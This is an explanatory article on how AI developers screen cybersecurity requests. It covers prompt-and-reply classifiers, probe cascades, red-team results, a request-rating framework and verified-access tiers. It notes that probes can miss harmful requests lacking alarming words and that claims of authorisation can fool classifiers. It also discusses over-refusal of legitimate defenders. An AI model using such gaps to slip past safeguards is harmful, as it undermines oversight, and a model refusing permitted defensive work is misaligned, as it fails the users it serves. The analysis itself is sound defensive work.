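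The main weakness of the case for blocking broadly is that nobody knows *C*. If *C* were 10,000, the rule would block every request in that deployment unless the classifier had some evidence that the request was harmless, because the base rate of harmful requests was 1 in 10,000. A developer who believed *C* was that high would have reason to doubt whether to release the model at all.

*C* also varies between requests. Refusing to help with a student's exercise does little harm, but refusing to help a company respond to an ongoing intrusion may do a great deal. A block also prevents less harm if the attacker can switch to an open-weight model. Hugging Face complained of this asymmetry, since no usage policy bound its attacker, but said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

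### Reading more of the exchange

One response is to give the classifier more context. Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers checked the user's prompt and the model's reply separately. According to Anthropic, they cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%, but required 23.7% more computation and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the 2026 paper on their successors, describes an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt, and two systems built around it that require less computation.

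Paid testers looked for high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The last two columns are calculated from the published results.

| System | Vulnerabilities found | Test queries | Found per million queries | Computing cost (exchange classifier = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 19 | 67 |
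| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 9 | 100 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 9 | 19 |
| Cascade with probes | 1 | 198,000 | 5 | About 2.5 |

The exchange classifier more than halved the rate of discovered vulnerabilities, but there were so few that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. The three newer systems together are better evidence of an improvement, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. All the questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the rates may not carry over to cybersecurity, where harmless requests resemble harmful ones more closely.

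In the two-stage cascade, a small classifier screens all traffic and sends about 10% of it to a stronger classifier. The cascade accounts for only part of the saving, because an update to the stronger classifier had already cut its cost by a factor of three. The final system replaces the small classifier with a probe, and a second probe and a classifier together judge the escalated exchanges. It flagged 0.05% of requests in a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, and it would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0.

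The best argument for a cascade is that a false alarm at the first stage doesn't affect the user, so the second stage can correct a probe that has reacted to a word. But Anthropic hasn't published results for matched pairs, so it isn't known how often that happens.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a different cascade that Google DeepMind tested on cyber misuse. A probe allows prompts with very low scores, blocks those with very high scores, and sends the rest to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. With Flash judging about 8% of the prompts, the cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide. In a separate result, a cascade of the two did better than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. But if a word pushes the probe's score high enough, the prompt is blocked without Flash judging it.

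Neither design can catch an attack that the probe misses. *Exstill* (2026) notes that the strong classifier receives only the traffic that the probe flags. If the probe relies on alarming words, a harmful request without them may never reach the classifier that would have detected it.

Reading the model's reply also doesn't help distinguish an attacker from a defender who sends the same text. The model writes its reply from that text, so both senders can expect the same kinds of reply. The reply shows what help the sender would get, but not who the sender is. Only material that differs between the two senders, such as earlier messages or project files, can help tell them apart.

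Some of that material consists of claims about authorisation, which anyone can make. Attackers can exploit a classifier that treats the phrase "authorized test" as evidence of good intent, but treating it as suspicious penalises honest users. The models in the student defence competition refused requests with such claims more often. Either way, the classifier still relies on vocabulary. Information from outside the conversation is harder to fake. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

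### Judging what the reply would do

In February 2026, Linder and colleagues proposed a content-based framework that rates the technical substance of a request on five parameters instead of guessing at intent.

| Parameter | What it measures | Lowest to highest rating |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | None or almost none, to full or near-full automation |
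| Offensive risk | The expected harm if the sender were hostile | Negligible, to critical or catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | The expertise that the reply would supply | Non-expert, to expert with ten or more years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much the reply could improve security | Negligible, to essential |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users make such requests | Extremely rare, to extremely common |

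One of their examples is a request to review a company's DNS configuration, the settings that tell other computers where to find its website and deliver its email. The user wants the model to propose protections against forged records and forged email, or to report on the trade-offs if they might slow the system down. The experts gave it these ratings:

- **Contribution:** none or almost none, since the reply would carry out no part of an attack.
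- **Risk:** medium, presumably because a wrong DNS setting can take a company's website and email offline.
- **Complexity:** practitioner, the level of someone with roughly three to ten years' experience.
- **Benefit:** significant.
- **Frequency:** quite uncommon.

A developer then needs a rule that turns the ratings into a decision. Linder and colleagues sketch three. The strictest allows a request only if its risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate, so it blocks the DNS review. It leaves out how much the model would contribute to an attack. The other two rules use all five parameters, and both allow the review. Linder and colleagues don't recommend any of them, and they say the strictest would block many useful defensive requests.

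The strongest argument for the framework is that it makes the correct label depend on the text alone, so identical requests always deserve the same decision. The developer weighs the likely benefit to all honest senders against the harm a hostile sender could do, much as in the cost calculation above. An honest penetration tester whose work requires a high-risk reply still gets a refusal.

Ignoring intent altogether also discards some good evidence. Anyone can claim authorisation, but a defender has little reason to announce a plan to rob somebody. A policy could disregard claims of authorisation and still act on stated plans to do harm.

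In principle, the framework reduces reliance on vocabulary. Adding the word "attack" to the DNS request wouldn't change any of the five ratings. But some single words should change them. Linder and colleagues compare two nearly identical requests for a way to make software start automatically, one on Windows and the other on a Cisco network device. The Windows request is rated low risk and quite common among legitimate users, while the Cisco request is rated medium risk and quite uncommon. A tester who swapped the two product names and expected the same decision would wrongly report a shortcut.

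The biggest obstacle is that people assigned these ratings by hand, and Linder and colleagues leave open how to automate them. A classifier trained to predict the ratings from text could learn to associate "exploit" with high risk, just as it could learn to associate the word with blocking. The shortcut would then affect the decision through the ratings. This might make it easier to find, because a developer could change the word and see which rating changed.

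Experts also disagree about some ratings. Linder and colleagues call the frequency ratings highly subjective because they depend on where each expert has worked. The framework judges each request separately, so it can miss harm that builds over a series of requests. Linder and colleagues therefore call the framework necessary but not sufficient, and suggest combining it with checks across requests and wider access for verified users.

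### Checking who is asking

Account verification adds information that the text lacks. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows the same prompt, a request for a working demonstration of a published vulnerability, submitted from a default account and a verified one. The default account gets a warning or a refusal, and the verified account gets the requested program.

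The possible gain is large. Suppose that 60,000 of the 99,000 defenders in the earlier example pass verification, along with 20 of the 1,000 attackers:

| Senders | Defenders | Attackers | Share of attackers | Cheaper decision when *C* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 60,000 | 20 | 0.03% | Allow |
| Unverified | 39,000 | 980 | 2.5% | Block |

The total loss falls from 99,000 units to 59,000, but the share of attackers among unverified senders rises from 1% to 2.5% because most of the defenders have left that group. An honest user who can't or won't verify now looks more suspicious than before, even when sending the same request.

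Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three tiers since October 2026:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a reported flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations only | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
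| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of power grids and other critical systems | Organisations only | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must supply registration details and attest to security controls such as multi-factor authentication. Red Team applicants also need evidence of their work, such as testing accreditation or a redacted report. Anthropic reviews Specialized applicants together with the US government. Every tier still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious intent.

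The programme excludes everyone on Claude's free plan. A freelance penetration tester can apply as an individual, but only for Defense Access, which doesn't cover penetration testing. An earlier October version of Anthropic's page lists further grounds for exclusion, including an identity Anthropic can't confirm and a legal environment in which somebody could compel access. It also says Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

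OpenAI divides its programme, Daybreak, into Blue for most defensive work and Red for advanced testing. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individuals must pass an identity check and, since September, log in with a hardware-backed passkey, which makes a stolen account harder to use.

Removing a filter may change little if the model itself still refuses. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports tests on a set of sensitive requests, such as developing exploit chains. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its standard safeguards and 2.0% under Blue, which removes the external filters, because the model itself refused nearly all the rest. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers only under Red, completed 95.0%.

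Blue also covers less than it first did. In August, a security architect quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* said Blue closed the gap that had stopped Hugging Face's responders. By late November, OpenAI was applying its standard safeguards to Blue users of its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Users who want fewer refusals on those models need Red, which is closed to individual applicants, with a few exceptions. Neither tier allows use in products for customers.

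Verification also has to happen before an emergency. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme after the intrusion, but Hugging Face had needed help within hours, so even Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access would have been too slow.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raises the broader objection that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. A small testing firm without accreditation or another recognised credential must have been registered for at least a year to get Anthropic's Red Team Access, while an established competitor may already have it. Restricting access this way may be justified to keep exploit development away from criminals, but it gives the two companies considerable influence over a market in which they also sell products.

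For approved users, verification reduces reliance on vocabulary because the developer can determine authorisation from the account and ignore any claims about it in the prompt. The classifier may still react to other wording, and Anthropic warns approved users that some permitted work may still be blocked.

The old classifier still applies to everyone else. OpenAI's warning to default users suggests rephrasing a request if the flag seems wrong, which would help only if the wording had influenced the decision. A graphics programmer who is blocked because a Rust file contains `unsafe` isn't doing security work and doesn't need permission to do it. Anthropic says that everyday secure development requires no verification, and its three tiers cover Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but not Fable.
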